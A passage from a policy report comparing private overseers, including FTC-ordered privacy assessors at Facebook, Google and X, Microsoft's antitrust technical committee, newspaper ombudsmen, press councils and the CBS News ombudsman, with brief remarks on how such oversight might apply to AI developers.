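The threat can also come from outside the federal government. *Responsive regulation*, a later account by Braithwaite of his ideas, suggests "networked escalation" for poor countries whose governments struggle to control powerful corporations. A weak regulator recruits other organisations to add pressure it cannot apply alone. In the United States, these could include state attorneys general, insurers, large customers and lawyers for people the company has harmed. An ombudsman who can publish freely might give all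 of them something to act on. But this threat is less dependable than one from a well-staffed agency, since a state may have other priorities.

A conscientious company may benefit from an overseer even without a threat of enforcement, because the overseer may find errors that managers would want to correct. The clean plants in Toffel and Short's research suggest that such companies do respond. But the public most needs protection from companies that are less conscientious.

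### From factories to software

None of this evidence comes from chatbots or social networks, and some of it applies poorly to them. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but there is no such limit on how often a chatbot may mislead a teenager, so two honest assessors could reach different verdicts. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American chemical plants had to report their emissions every year, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without comparable figures for AI incidents, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company's promises have changed its conduct.

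Software also changes faster than a factory, so an assessor may approve one version of a model shortly before the company replaces it. And a company may not know what its own product has done, as with Anthropic and the visa applications.

In other respects software is easier to check. A tester with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions in a day, and a second tester can repeat a sample of them for much less than it costs to send engineers back to a chemical plant. Unannounced repeat checks like those used in Gujarat should therefore be practical for AI, as long as the company cannot choose which version the testers see.

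Like the nuclear companies, the leading AI developers are few and partly share a reputation. A disaster caused by one could bring strict laws for all. But they compete fiercely for customers and investors, so a developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose business to one that doesn't. This makes a purely voluntary version of INPO less promising for AI than it was for nuclear power.

The lesson about who hires the tester probably applies best to AI, because it concerns people's incentives more than what they measure. A tester who needs a company's permission to keep working is tempted to go easy on the company, whether the test is of an effluent pipe or a language model. A regulator today would also depend on an AI developer's staff for much the same reason that the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers to explain MCAS, which was itself software.

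## Outside assessors and monitors under legal settlements

Outside assessors are the private overseers closest to law enforcement. When the FTC settles with a company that has mishandled personal data, it often makes the company hire an assessor to check on it, sometimes for 20 years. Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X all have 20-year FTC orders, according to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation.

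### How the FTC's model works

When a company settles an FTC privacy complaint, the consent order usually bans it from repeating the deception and requires it to set up a programme to protect people's data. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) asks the FTC to cancel the 2022 order against X, formerly Twitter, and attaches a copy. The order requires X to review the risks to users' data every year, test its safeguards, and assess the privacy risks of any new feature that uses personal data before launching it. The last requirement would cover AI features that use personal data, and most AI developers have no such duty under federal law.

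X proposes and pays the assessor, but an FTC official can reject its choice. X must give the assessor all relevant information that is not legally privileged. The assessor must test the programme independently and cannot rely mainly on what managers say. The first report covers one year, and each later report covers two.

The FTC automatically receives only the first report. X keeps the later ones and must hand them over within ten days if the agency asks. The FTC can also demand the assessor's working documents, and the assessor cannot refuse by calling them trade secrets. This gives the FTC excellent access, provided that its reduced staff have time to request the documents and read them.

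An assessor who finds a serious breach can't order the company to fix it. The FTC has to bring a new case, in which it can seek civil penalties.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling people they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. The resulting order became final in August 2012 and required an assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

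In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz app to collect data through Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook's settings at the time let the app collect information about their friends too. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook eventually estimated that the app might have taken data from up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not warn its users.

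PwC's reports were all favourable. Its report for February 2015 to February 2017 found Facebook's controls effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected people's privacy. The scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

PwC may have done roughly what the order asked. Facebook designed its own privacy programme, and PwC tested whether the controls worked as management said. Controls can work as designed while an app collects data about millions of people who never installed it. No public evidence shows that PwC softened its findings to please Facebook. But an assessor chosen and paid by the company has little reason to question the programme's design, and company-paid auditors in the Gujarat trial did much worse than fail to question a design.

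### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order. The new order, which took effect in 2020, required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Although Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, he cannot dismiss the directors alone. He must also personally certify the company's compliance. The assessor now has to gather evidence independently and report to the committee every quarter, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

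Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it did not change the company's incentive to collect as much data as possible for advertising.

The next assessor was much more critical than PwC. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed "substantial risks to the public". The FTC also accused the company, by then called Meta, of misleading parents about its Messenger Kids app and misrepresenting how much data app developers received, The Record reported. The assessor's criticism suggests that the stricter terms helped, though Meta's programme and the assessor had also changed.

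The FTC proposed a third set of terms. *FTC can move forward with plans to impose tough new privacy restrictions*, from The Record, described a ban on making money from young people's data and limits on facial recognition. Before launching anything new, Meta would also have needed the assessor to confirm in writing that its privacy programme fully complied, which would have given the assessor something close to a veto.

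None of these terms has taken effect, because Meta and the government disagree about who can change the order. In a lawsuit against the FTC, Meta (2023) explained that the 2020 settlement consists of a court decree with an FTC order attached. Meta argues that only the court can change the terms. At an FTC (2024) hearing, Meta's lawyer pointed out that in the 2012 order, but not in the 2020 order, Facebook had expressly agreed to later modifications. The government replied in April 2026 that Meta had settled knowing the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026).

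A judge ruled in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the dispute. An appeals court disagreed in May 2025 and sent the dispute back to him, MLex reported in *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). Meta was still arguing in late 2026 that the court had jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The 2020 order remains in force, but the FTC has spent three and a half years trying to act on what it learned from the assessor and others.

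A New Mexico state judge has since ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The amount is five times the FTC's penalty, although an appeal could reduce or overturn the order.

### Google, Twitter and TRUSTe

Google's October 2011 order settled a complaint that the company had used Gmail customers' information to launch a social network, Buzz, without proper consent. Within months Google was placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser, after telling users that Safari's default settings would block them. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered this before Google's first assessment was due. In 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because the company was already under an order.

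Twitter's first order, also from 2011, followed break-ins by hackers and required outside assessments of its security every two years. From 2013 to 2019 Twitter helped advertisers reach people by using the phone numbers and email addresses they had provided to secure their accounts. The practice continued for more than six years under the order. X Corp. emphasises that Twitter found and disclosed the problem itself, which is to its credit. The assessors may never have examined the advertising system, because the order was mainly about keeping intruders out. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million and accepted the stricter order that X now wants to end.

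At Facebook, Google and Twitter, someone other than the assessor exposed the violation. These cases are discouraging, but they are a biased sample, because the public never hears about faults that an assessor finds and the company quietly fixes.

An assessor can also come under pressure from the regulator. David Roque of the accounting firm EY, Twitter's assessor after the 2022 order, testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before the work began. He said the agency had given EY a list of expected procedures and indicated that it expected EY to find deficiencies. The FTC had good reason to specify the tests after PwC's reports on Facebook, but telling an assessor what to find would defeat the purpose of hiring one. EY resigned in early 2023, and the FTC approved the consulting firm FTI as EY's replacement. FTI found no material violations between May 2023 and May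 2025.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it reviewed every client each year. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping that review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The case shows that the FTC can use the ordinary ban on deception against a checker that misleads consumers, but that is harder to do with an assessor whose reports consumers never see.

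### Committees of engineers

Courts have given outside experts more independence in antitrust cases. In 2002 a federal judge approved a settlement between Microsoft and the Justice Department over Microsoft's abuse of its Windows monopoly. The settlement created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus. Its members could read the company's source code, inspect documents and interview employees.

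The committee's expertise helped it find serious errors in the technical instructions that Microsoft had to give competitors for making their software work with Windows. An accounting firm checking Microsoft's paperwork would probably have missed these errors, which showed up only when engineers tried to use the instructions. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of this material and to extend parts of the decree, which was due to end in 2007. The last provisions expired in 2011. Economists still disagree about how much the decree did for competition.

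The table applies the six questions to Microsoft's committee and to two of the FTC's assessors.

| Question | Facebook assessor, 2012 order | X assessor, 2022 order | Microsoft committee, 2002 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Facebook, with FTC approval | X, with FTC approval | The government and Microsoft, one member each; those two choose a third |
| Who pays? | Facebook | X | Microsoft |
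| What can it see? | Evidence on the privacy controls that Facebook designed | All relevant records and systems, except privileged material | Source code, documents and staff |
| What can it compel? | No changes | No changes | No changes |
| What may it publish? | Nothing itself; the FTC released redacted reports | Nothing itself; the FTC can obtain its reports | Nothing itself; it reported to the government |
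| What follows if the company ignores it? | FTC can seek penalties for breaking the order | FTC can seek penalties for breaking the order | Government could go to court, but not use the committee's findings as evidence |

The bar on using the committee's findings in court probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but it meant the government had to prove any violation from scratch. The FTC, by contrast, can obtain its assessors' reports and documents and build a case on them. The FTC could combine the strengths of both models by choosing the assessor itself and requiring engineers on the team.

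The newest committee will oversee Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The court appoints a technical committee of experts in fields such as software, AI and data privacy to help enforce the judgment. Members can examine Google's source code and algorithms in confidence, and must not have worked for Google or its competitors in the previous six months. Google appealed in January 2026.

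### The push to loosen consent orders

Companies have complained about FTC orders for years, and in 2026 they found allies in Congress and at the agency. At the April hearing that Lima-Strong transcribed, Senator Ted Cruz said consent orders "read more like legislation than case-specific remedies". He argued that companies accept them because a public fight with the FTC could ruin their reputations. He wants Congress to reform the orders, which he says could lower prices and encourage investment.

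FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June that his staff were reviewing the usual 20-year term of the agency's consent orders. He thinks 20 years may suit a fraudulent business but is probably too long for a legitimate one whose violation was not flagrant, and he said other federal agencies use shorter terms. The 20-year term was a concession to business, because the FTC's administrative orders never expired until the mid-1990s. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) notes that federal court orders still have no automatic end date. John Villafranco, a lawyer who represents companies, has proposed a ten-year term. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026) write that the FTC of 1914 could issue only cease-and-desist orders, which companies could break without penalty.

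Assessments are usually the most expensive part of an order because the assessor has to test everything afresh every two years, according to Bridegan and Karman (2026) in *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree*. X says it has spent nearly $17 million responding to the FTC's enforcement of its order since 2022, or about $4 million a year, which is substantial but small beside the $150 million penalty. X also says it has answered more than 200 demand letters since Elon Musk bought the company. That figure probably counts individual requests, because elsewhere in its petition X gives a pace of about one letter every two weeks, and 200 letters would take nearly eight years at that pace.

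X's petition, filed on May 15, 2026, also argues that the order should end because Musk has replaced the managers responsible for the violation and other privacy laws already require most of what the order does. It cites a California appeals court's finding that Twitter's privacy policy did disclose its use of contact details for advertising. X also argues that engineers who prepare for assessments could be building AI instead, and cites the FTC's decision to cancel the Rytr order. It accuses the FTC under Lina Khan of abusing the order by asking which journalists had seen Twitter's internal files.

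Khan defended those questions in a 2024 letter to Congress. She said Musk had told employees to give outsiders a level of access that would have violated the order, and that experienced security staff had stepped in to limit it. If her account is right, the order gave employees who wanted to protect users more power to do so.

An Iowa-led group of 12 states supports X's petition to scrap the FTC order, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Privacy groups oppose it. Budington (2026) argues in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its obligations by changing its name. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Twitter had already broken one order, and both Republican commissioners voted for the second and called it an "excellent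 settlement". The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that cancelling the order would look like a political pardon. Ferguson told MLex that he would follow the law and was not worried about appearances.

The reformers' case for shorter orders is stronger than their case for narrower ones. Facebook, Google and Twitter all began the conduct that led to their penalties within about two years of accepting their first orders, so a ten-year term would have covered much of it. But the Twitter violation supports broad requirements. An order that only required Twitter to keep hackers out would not have stopped it from misusing phone numbers, but a privacy review of its advertising system might have.

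A company that wants to end a court decree has to persuade a judge as well as the government. TikTok's August settlement depended partly on a court ending the 2019 decree against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The Justice Department supported ending it, arguing that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed, according to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. Judge George Wu wrote that he could not tell without more details whether the changes amounted to a "durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). On September 21 he refused to end the decree, saying the department had given him no information about why he should, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

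X has asked the FTC to end the agency's order by December 31, 2026, before the company has to start preparing for its next assessment, which covers the two years to May 2027. Ferguson and Mark Meador could cancel the order without a judge's approval, but they do not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

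## News ombudsmen, press councils and the CBS News ombudsman

The First Amendment protects editorial decisions from the government, so no federal agency can make a newspaper pay an outsider to inspect its reporting. The FTC can impose that kind of inspection on a social network's privacy programme. American news organisations that wanted an overseer had to appoint their own, and from 1967 a few did. These ombudsmen couldn't order corrections or fines, but some could publish whatever they found, which an FTC assessor cannot do.

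CBS News got its ombudsman another way, through Skydance's promise to the FCC during its purchase of Paramount, the network's parent company.

### Ombudsmen at three newspapers

In the summer of 1967, A.H. Raskin, an editor at The New York Times, wrote that every paper needed a "Department of Internal Criticism". Norman Isaacs, editor of the Courier-Journal in Louisville, Kentucky, read the article and "went looking for an ombudsman" the next day, according to Zagoria (1986), who later worked as an ombudsman at The Washington Post.

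Isaacs chose John Herchenroeder, who had been the paper's city editor for 20 years. Herchenroeder handled about 3,000 calls and letters a year. He also started daily corrections columns in the Courier-Journal and its sister paper, according to the Organization of News Ombuds and Standards Editors' *The idea takes form*.

Ben Bradlee, executive editor of The Washington Post, appointed the country's second ombudsman in 1970. Other editors objected that the editor should be a paper's ultimate ombudsman. Bradlee replied that no editor could read everything in the paper (Tate, *What do ombudsmen do?*, 1984). The Post's ombudsman was the first with the power to comment on the paper's performance, according to Newswatch's *The lowly newspaper ombudsman is now poised to be a star* (2006).

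The Washington Post ombudsman's power to question staff mattered most in 1981, when Janet Cooke, a reporter, won a Pulitzer Prize for a story about an eight-year-old heroin addict and then admitted that she had made him up. Bill Green, the ombudsman, interviewed the paper's staff and published a 14,000-word account in the Post of how the story had got past its editors. An outside critic could have condemned the episode but could not have gone into the newsroom and asked who had checked the story. In 2013 the Post replaced its independent ombudsman with a representative on its own staff who handled readers' complaints.

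The New York Times resisted appointing an ombudsman until 2003, when its reporter Jayson Blair resigned after inventing or copying parts of dozens of articles. The paper then created a public editor, who could question its journalists and write columns that the newsroom could not veto. The first, Daniel Okrent, criticised the paper's coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction in a 2004 column.

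The Times abolished the position in 2017. It argued that instant online criticism had made ombudsmen an anachronism, according to a later Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What’s he doing?* (2026). The argument is reasonable when it comes to finding errors, since thousands of readers will notice more errors than a single public editor can. But readers on social media can't make an editor explain a decision, and they often don't know which of their suspicions are right.

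Many other papers dropped their ombudsmen because they ran short of money. In 2008 the Courier-Journal cut the position it had pioneered, according to the blog post *Pink slips for newspaper ombudsmen* (2008). NPR and PBS are now among the last American news organisations with a full-time public editor.

Even in good times, few newspapers had an ombudsman. Bailey (1990) counted 31 among more than 1,600 daily newspapers, or fewer than one for every fifty papers. The ombudsmen's organisation puts the peak at about 35, so Poynter's (2021) figure of nearly 50 papers by 1980 is probably too high. Bailey blamed editors, who insisted on scrutinising government and business but were mostly indifferent or hostile to any systematic oversight of themselves.

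An editor who appointed an ombudsman could also abolish the position. The St. Petersburg paper in Florida did so in 1980 after its editor and the ombudsman disagreed, Tate reported, and at least six other papers had tried the idea and given it up by 1984. An ombudsman at such a paper could write freely, but probably knew that a disagreement with the editor could end the position.

### The National News Council

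A press council, or news council, avoids that problem because it is separate from the newspaper it judges. It is a standing panel, usually of journalists and members of the public, that hears complaints about many news organisations.

The United States had a national press council from 1973 to 1984. A group of journalists and others set it up with foundation money while President Nixon was attacking the press. Nine of its 15 members came from the general public and six from journalism. One of its first subjects was Nixon's complaint that television networks' reporting was "outrageous, vicious and distorted". The council decided to investigate the complaint without the White House's help, according to Fisk (1973), in *News Council to Pursue Nixon's TV news complaint*.

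Anyone could complain to the council, but complainants first had to promise not to sue the news organisation for libel or take the matter to the FCC. Editors had feared that an unfavourable ruling would encourage lawsuits, and broadcasters did not want the council to prejudge cases that might reach the FCC. Once complainants had promised, investigators questioned the journalists and the panel ruled. When the council closed, Time reported that it had found about a third of complaints at least partly justified.

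The council could publish its rulings, but the newspaper it criticised did not have to print them. So a person with a strong libel case was asked to give up a chance of damages for a ruling that the paper's readers might never see. This probably helps explain why the council heard only 242 formal complaints in 11 years, according to the encyclopedia entry *National News Council*.

The New York Times refused from the start to give the council any information, saying that such judgments would "encourage an atmosphere of regulation". Richard Salant, then president of CBS News, thought the Times was being stubborn. He said everyone had the right to look over his shoulder "except the Government". Salant later became president of the council and led it until it closed. He admitted that the public didn't seem to know it existed and the press didn't find it useful. The American Journalism Review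 attributed its closure to "lack of money and media cooperation".

State councils had the same weakness. Minnesota's began in 1971 and upheld about half of its complaints, but closed in 2011 as its funding and caseload shrank. Washington state's council, the last in the country, could not make a news outlet attend a hearing or publish the result, according to iMediaEthics' *Seattle TV News Invaded Privacy, Erred in Undercover Report*.

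Press councils have lasted better outside the United States. New Zealand's can require a publication to print a summary of a ruling against it. Canada's National NewsMedia Council was still publishing decisions in 2026, including one that upheld part of a complaint against the Toronto Sun, according to its page of rulings headed *Henderson v National Post*.

Britain's experience is less encouraging. British newspapers set up a council in 1953 because the government was threatening to regulate them by law, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that industries regulate themselves when they fear something stricter. But the Leveson Inquiry, which examined British newspapers after journalists hacked people's phones, found that some of the practices that led to a royal commission in 1947 had effectively recurred. People had also kept proposing similar remedies. Newspapers probably stop fearing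 regulation when governments threaten it for decades without acting. In the United States, the First Amendment makes such a threat hard to believe.

### Did they improve the news?

In the year before the Los Angeles Times opened an office for readers' complaints, 526 subscribers cancelled for "editorial reasons", according to The Christian Science Monitor. Between March 1999 and March 2000, after the office opened, 43 did.

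A fall of more than 90% in cancellations is hard to dismiss, but there was no comparison with similar papers that lacked such an office. Cancellations also measure readers' anger rather than the paper's accuracy. The reader representative at the Hartford Courant told the Monitor that returning phone calls solved a good part of the problem. If so, an ombudsman could keep subscribers happy without changing the coverage.

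Publishers may have appointed ombudsmen partly to win back trust. The academic paper *Addressing the error of our ways in metajournalistic discourse* (2026) describes the rise of ombudsmen as an industry-wide response to a crisis of credibility. Their work can still be worthwhile, since a newspaper can regain trust by becoming more trustworthy. But nobody appears to have tested newspaper ombudsmen as rigorously as Duflo and her colleagues tested pollution auditors in Gujarat, and the newspapers that chose to appoint one may already have been more careful than others.

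Ugland (2008), in *The legitimacy and moral authority of the National News Council (USA)*, concluded that the council probably did more to entrench journalists' existing standards than to change them. The council judged complaints by conventional journalistic ethics and repeatedly stressed the media's First Amendment rights. Readers could get a hearing if they thought a reporter had broken the profession's rules, but they probably got little from the council if they thought the rules themselves were wrong.

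### The FCC's power over CBS

The FCC's public-interest test for licence transfers comes from section 310(d) of the Communications Act. The agency may attach conditions to its approval or rely on promises the companies make. If it can't find that a deal serves the public interest, it must send it to a hearing, which can take so long that the deal falls through. But section 326 of the Act denies the FCC any power of censorship, and the First Amendment applies to broadcasters too.

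CBS came under pressure over an October 2024 *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, then vice president and Trump's opponent. Trump sued the network over how it edited the interview. The Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, filed a complaint of "news distortion" with the FCC. It also asked the agency to make Skydance's purchase of Paramount conditional on ending what the firm considered CBS's political bias.

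Skydance and Paramount objected strongly at first. In January 2025 they told the FCC that conditions about viewpoints would replace CBS's editorial judgment and amount to an attack on the First Amendment, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the order approving the deal. The law firm replied that Skydance could take steps that left editing to CBS, such as appointing an independent ombudsman or board with reliable funding, "real power" and politically balanced decision-makers.

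By July the FCC had been reviewing the Paramount-Skydance deal for 250 days, longer than its informal target of 180, according to TheWrap's *Skydance to Eliminate DEI at Paramount, Appoint CBS News Ombudsman*. Early that month Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. StreamTV Insider's *FCC greenlights $8B Paramount-Skydance deal* reported that the money would go to his future presidential library.

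On July 22 Skydance wrote two letters to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr. One promised to end Paramount's diversity programmes. The other promised programming with a range of political viewpoints, and an ombudsman to "receive and evaluate any complaints of bias or other concerns involving CBS". The ombudsman would report to Paramount's president and stay in place for at least two years. Skydance called these promises "voluntary commitments". It adopted the law firm's idea of an ombudsman but left out the guaranteed funding, the balanced panel and the real power.

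The FCC approved the deal two days later by two votes to one, with its only Democrat, Anna Gomez, opposed (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Its order is unclear about how firmly the promises bind Paramount. The FCC wrote in a footnote that the approval "is not conditional", but in the conclusion it made the approval "subject to the commitments". If Paramount dismissed its ombudsman early, each side could cite part of the order in its favor. That dispute is unlikely because the promise is so easy to keep. Paramount didn't promise that the ombudsman would work a minimum number of hours, publish anything or have access to journalists' records.

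In the same order, the FCC rejected a request from labour unions to make Skydance maintain a certain level of programming by union members. It said the First Amendment and section 326 barred it from doing so. By that reasoning, the FCC probably could not have ordered CBS to broadcast a range of political views either, but Skydance's letter made such an order unnecessary.

The FCC also pointed to its 2011 approval of Comcast's purchase of NBC as a precedent. In that approval, it cited NBC's ombudsman as an effective way to prevent editorial bias. But NBC's ombudsman was meant to protect the news division from its corporate owners, while the CBS ombudsman reports to the owner's management.

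### Carr's defence

Carr told PBS in July 2025 that the arrangement did not violate press freedom because the ombudsman would answer to the company, not the FCC. The broadcaster would deal with complaints "in the first instance", and the FCC would step in only if it received a complaint about news distortion, according to Communications Daily's *Carr Defends Skydance/Paramount Conditions in PBS Interview*. Fortune (2025) reported that he has also argued that Americans no longer trust national news organisations to report fairly.

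He is right about who receives the ombudsman's findings, and a monitor who sent the FCC regular reports on CBS's politics would be far more dangerous. But the FCC's complaint proceeding against CBS over the Harris interview was still open when he gave his own interview, so the company knew that the FCC might take up a complaint the ombudsman had failed to settle.

The interviewer asked how the promises could be voluntary when the FCC was holding up the merger. Carr answered that earlier administrations had used merger reviews to require diversity programmes, and that he was "doing the same type of thing" in the opposite direction. This is a fair reply to Democrats who accepted the earlier conditions, but a poor one to the charge of coercion, because it more or less concedes that the FCC used its approval to get something it wanted. A company can hire people to look for political bias without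 needing federal approval, as Meta has done, but Skydance's letters reached the FCC two days before the vote.

### Kenneth Weinstein's record

Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein as CBS News ombudsman on September 8, 2025. He had run the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and had chaired the federal board that oversees Voice of America. He had little background in journalism. In 2024 he gave $6,600 to Trump's campaign and larger sums to other Republican causes, according to *CBS News’ new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* (Bauder, 2025). Straight Arrow News' *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias* cited a New York Post report that he would earn $250,000 a year for one day's work a month.

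Jeff Shell, then Paramount's president, said in the CBS News announcement that he had known Weinstein "for many years" and respected his judgment. They had served together on the Voice of America board, and Shell was choosing him for a job that reported to Shell. Complainants have less reason to assume an ombudsman is fair when he is a friend of the boss, though he may still be.

Viewers and employees can send Weinstein complaints through a website, anonymously if they wish. If he thinks a complaint needs action, he raises it with Paramount's executives, who decide whether to pass it on to CBS News. He has no public role. Suppose a viewer complains that a report on Gaza misquoted a doctor. Even if Weinstein agreed with her, the executives could drop the matter without telling her or the journalist who made the report.

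The New York Times reported in June 2026 that the CBS News ombudsman had made no public statement about the network's coverage or controversies in nine months. Three employees said he had not sent any guidance to the whole staff. Two people said he had told employees that he was scheduled to work one day a month, though another said he also answered queries at other times. If he worked only on those scheduled days, he would have to handle 250 complaints each day to match Herchenroeder's yearly total in Louisville.

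Paramount replied that Weinstein was doing the job as the company had always described it. It said he had "independently assessed the issues brought to him" and discussed them with management when appropriate. Outsiders can't check this, because Paramount has not published the number of complaints or what happened to them.

One complaint became public. In December 2025 Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, asked Weinstein for a full account of how CBS had edited an interview with Trump the month before. Weinstein did not reply, but Paramount's general counsel did, saying that CBS had cut the interview for length. That may well be true, but a general counsel's job is to defend the company, and Raskin had written to the ombudsman, the one person who was not supposed to do that.

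The same month, CBS postponed a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador, "Inside CECOT", hours before it was due to air. Its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, accused Bari Weiss, the network's new editor-in-chief, of delaying it for political reasons. CBS has denied editorial meddling. In a statement of September 24, 2026, in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark*, Alfonsi wrote that Weinstein "never called me" before or after the report eventually aired.

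Alfonsi has a grievance because CBS did not renew her contract, but she is well placed to know whether Weinstein rang her. She does not say that she sent him a complaint, so Paramount could argue that he deals only with what people bring to him. That is a weak excuse, because the network's best-known programme was in open dispute and he was supposed to hear employees' concerns. He may have looked into the delay privately, but he could not have done so properly without speaking to her.

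By June, Weiss had fired three *60 Minutes* journalists who accused her of injecting political bias into their stories. The CNN anchor Jake Tapper asked Carr whether Weinstein should investigate. "I don't think so," Carr said. That fits his view that the FCC doesn't direct the ombudsman. But he had also said the position would promote transparency and accountability, and the journalists were complaining of bias.

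Bloomberg's *Paramount’s Jeff Shell to Leave Post After Lawsuit Scandal* (2026) reported that Shell left Paramount in April 2026 after a gambler sued him and accused him of leaking inside information. The Associated Press noted that Paramount's board had found no evidence that he broke securities disclosure rules. Weinstein had reported to Shell. In June, after Shell's departure, the Times still described Weinstein as passing problems to Paramount's executives.

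### Government control, or an empty post?

Gomez's (2025) dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, accused the FCC of imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions" in violation of the First Amendment. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger* also called the conditions unprecedented. After Weinstein's appointment, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, wrote that Trump and Carr were getting exactly what they wanted.

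Other critics think the CBS News ombudsman does too little. Jeffrey Dvorkin, a former NPR ombudsman who wrote the profession's handbook, told the Times that ombudsmen should report to the public, usually in a weekly column. He asked "What's the point then?" of having an ombudsman who doesn't have to publish anything.

Techdirt's *Surprise* (2026), a scathing blog post, argues both that the administration wanted a direct line to CBS's management and that Weinstein has been largely pointless.

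Taken literally, the two criticisms conflict. An ombudsman who comes in once a month and doesn't call the reporter at the centre of the year's biggest dispute is not running the newsroom for the government. There is no public evidence that Weinstein has changed any story. The journalists who complain of interference blame Weiss, whom Paramount could have hired even if the FCC had never mentioned bias.

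Gomez's charge of government control doesn't depend on how active Weinstein is, because she made it before he had the job. She objected to the FCC obtaining editorial promises from a company that needed its approval, and that had already happened when Skydance sent its letters. Paramount needed the FCC's approval again in 2026 to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, so its executives had a reason to avoid annoying Carr regardless of what their ombudsman did. This explains how the ombudsman could be idle while the company faced real government pressure, but it doesn't prove that the executives changed any coverage.

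Secrecy makes the question harder to settle, because outsiders cannot tell whether Weinstein has passed dozens of complaints to management or none. If he has passed some on and management has acted on them, he has some influence, but nobody outside CBS can judge whether he uses it fairly.

Both criticisms can therefore hold, provided that the first is about how the FCC obtained the promise and the second is about how Paramount has kept it. They also point to a difficulty with any ombudsman that a government demands. If the FCC had insisted on weekly public reports and access to unedited interviews, Weinstein would have been more useful to viewers, but the government would have been interfering more deeply in the news. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* makes a similar double complaint about a separate editorial board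 for CNN and CBS News, whose five members Paramount's directors will all appoint, according to Katz (2026), in *Can Paramount’s CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?*

### CBS and the older posts

The table applies the six questions to CBS's ombudsman and three of the older overseers.

| Question | Washington Post ombudsman, 1970–2013 | New York Times public editor, 2003–2017 | National News Council, 1973–1984 | CBS News ombudsman, since 2025 |
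|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The Post | The Times | Its founders, independently of the outlets it judged | Paramount |
| Who pays? | The Post | The Times | Mainly foundations | Paramount |
| What can it see? | The newsroom, whose staff were expected to answer | The newsroom, whose staff were expected to answer | Whatever outlets chose to give it | Complaints; the FCC's order mentions no right to records |
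| What can it compel? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What may it publish? | Criticism of the Post, in the Post | Criticism of the Times, in the Times | Its rulings, which outlets did not have to print | He has no public role |
| What follows if it is ignored? | Readers could find out | Readers could find out | Bad publicity, if anyone noticed | Nothing that outsiders would see |

Paramount chose and pays Weinstein, as his critics often point out, and the Post likewise chose and paid Bill Green. The National News Council was much more independent of the press than either man, but it achieved less than Green did in 1981 because he could question the people responsible and present his findings to the paper's own readers.

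Whom the ombudsman answers to also matters more at CBS than it did at the Post. Green examined a reporter and her editors, but the most serious complaints at CBS concern managers whom Paramount put in charge, and Weinstein reports his findings to Paramount. A journalist who believes the owner is interfering has little reason to confide in Weinstein.

Paramount could fix part of this without the FCC. It could let Weinstein publish a regular column, or at least a count of the complaints he receives and what CBS did about them. Doing so voluntarily would raise no First Amendment problem. Paramount's promise to have an ombudsman expires in the second half of 2027.

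## Boards meant to protect newsrooms from their owners

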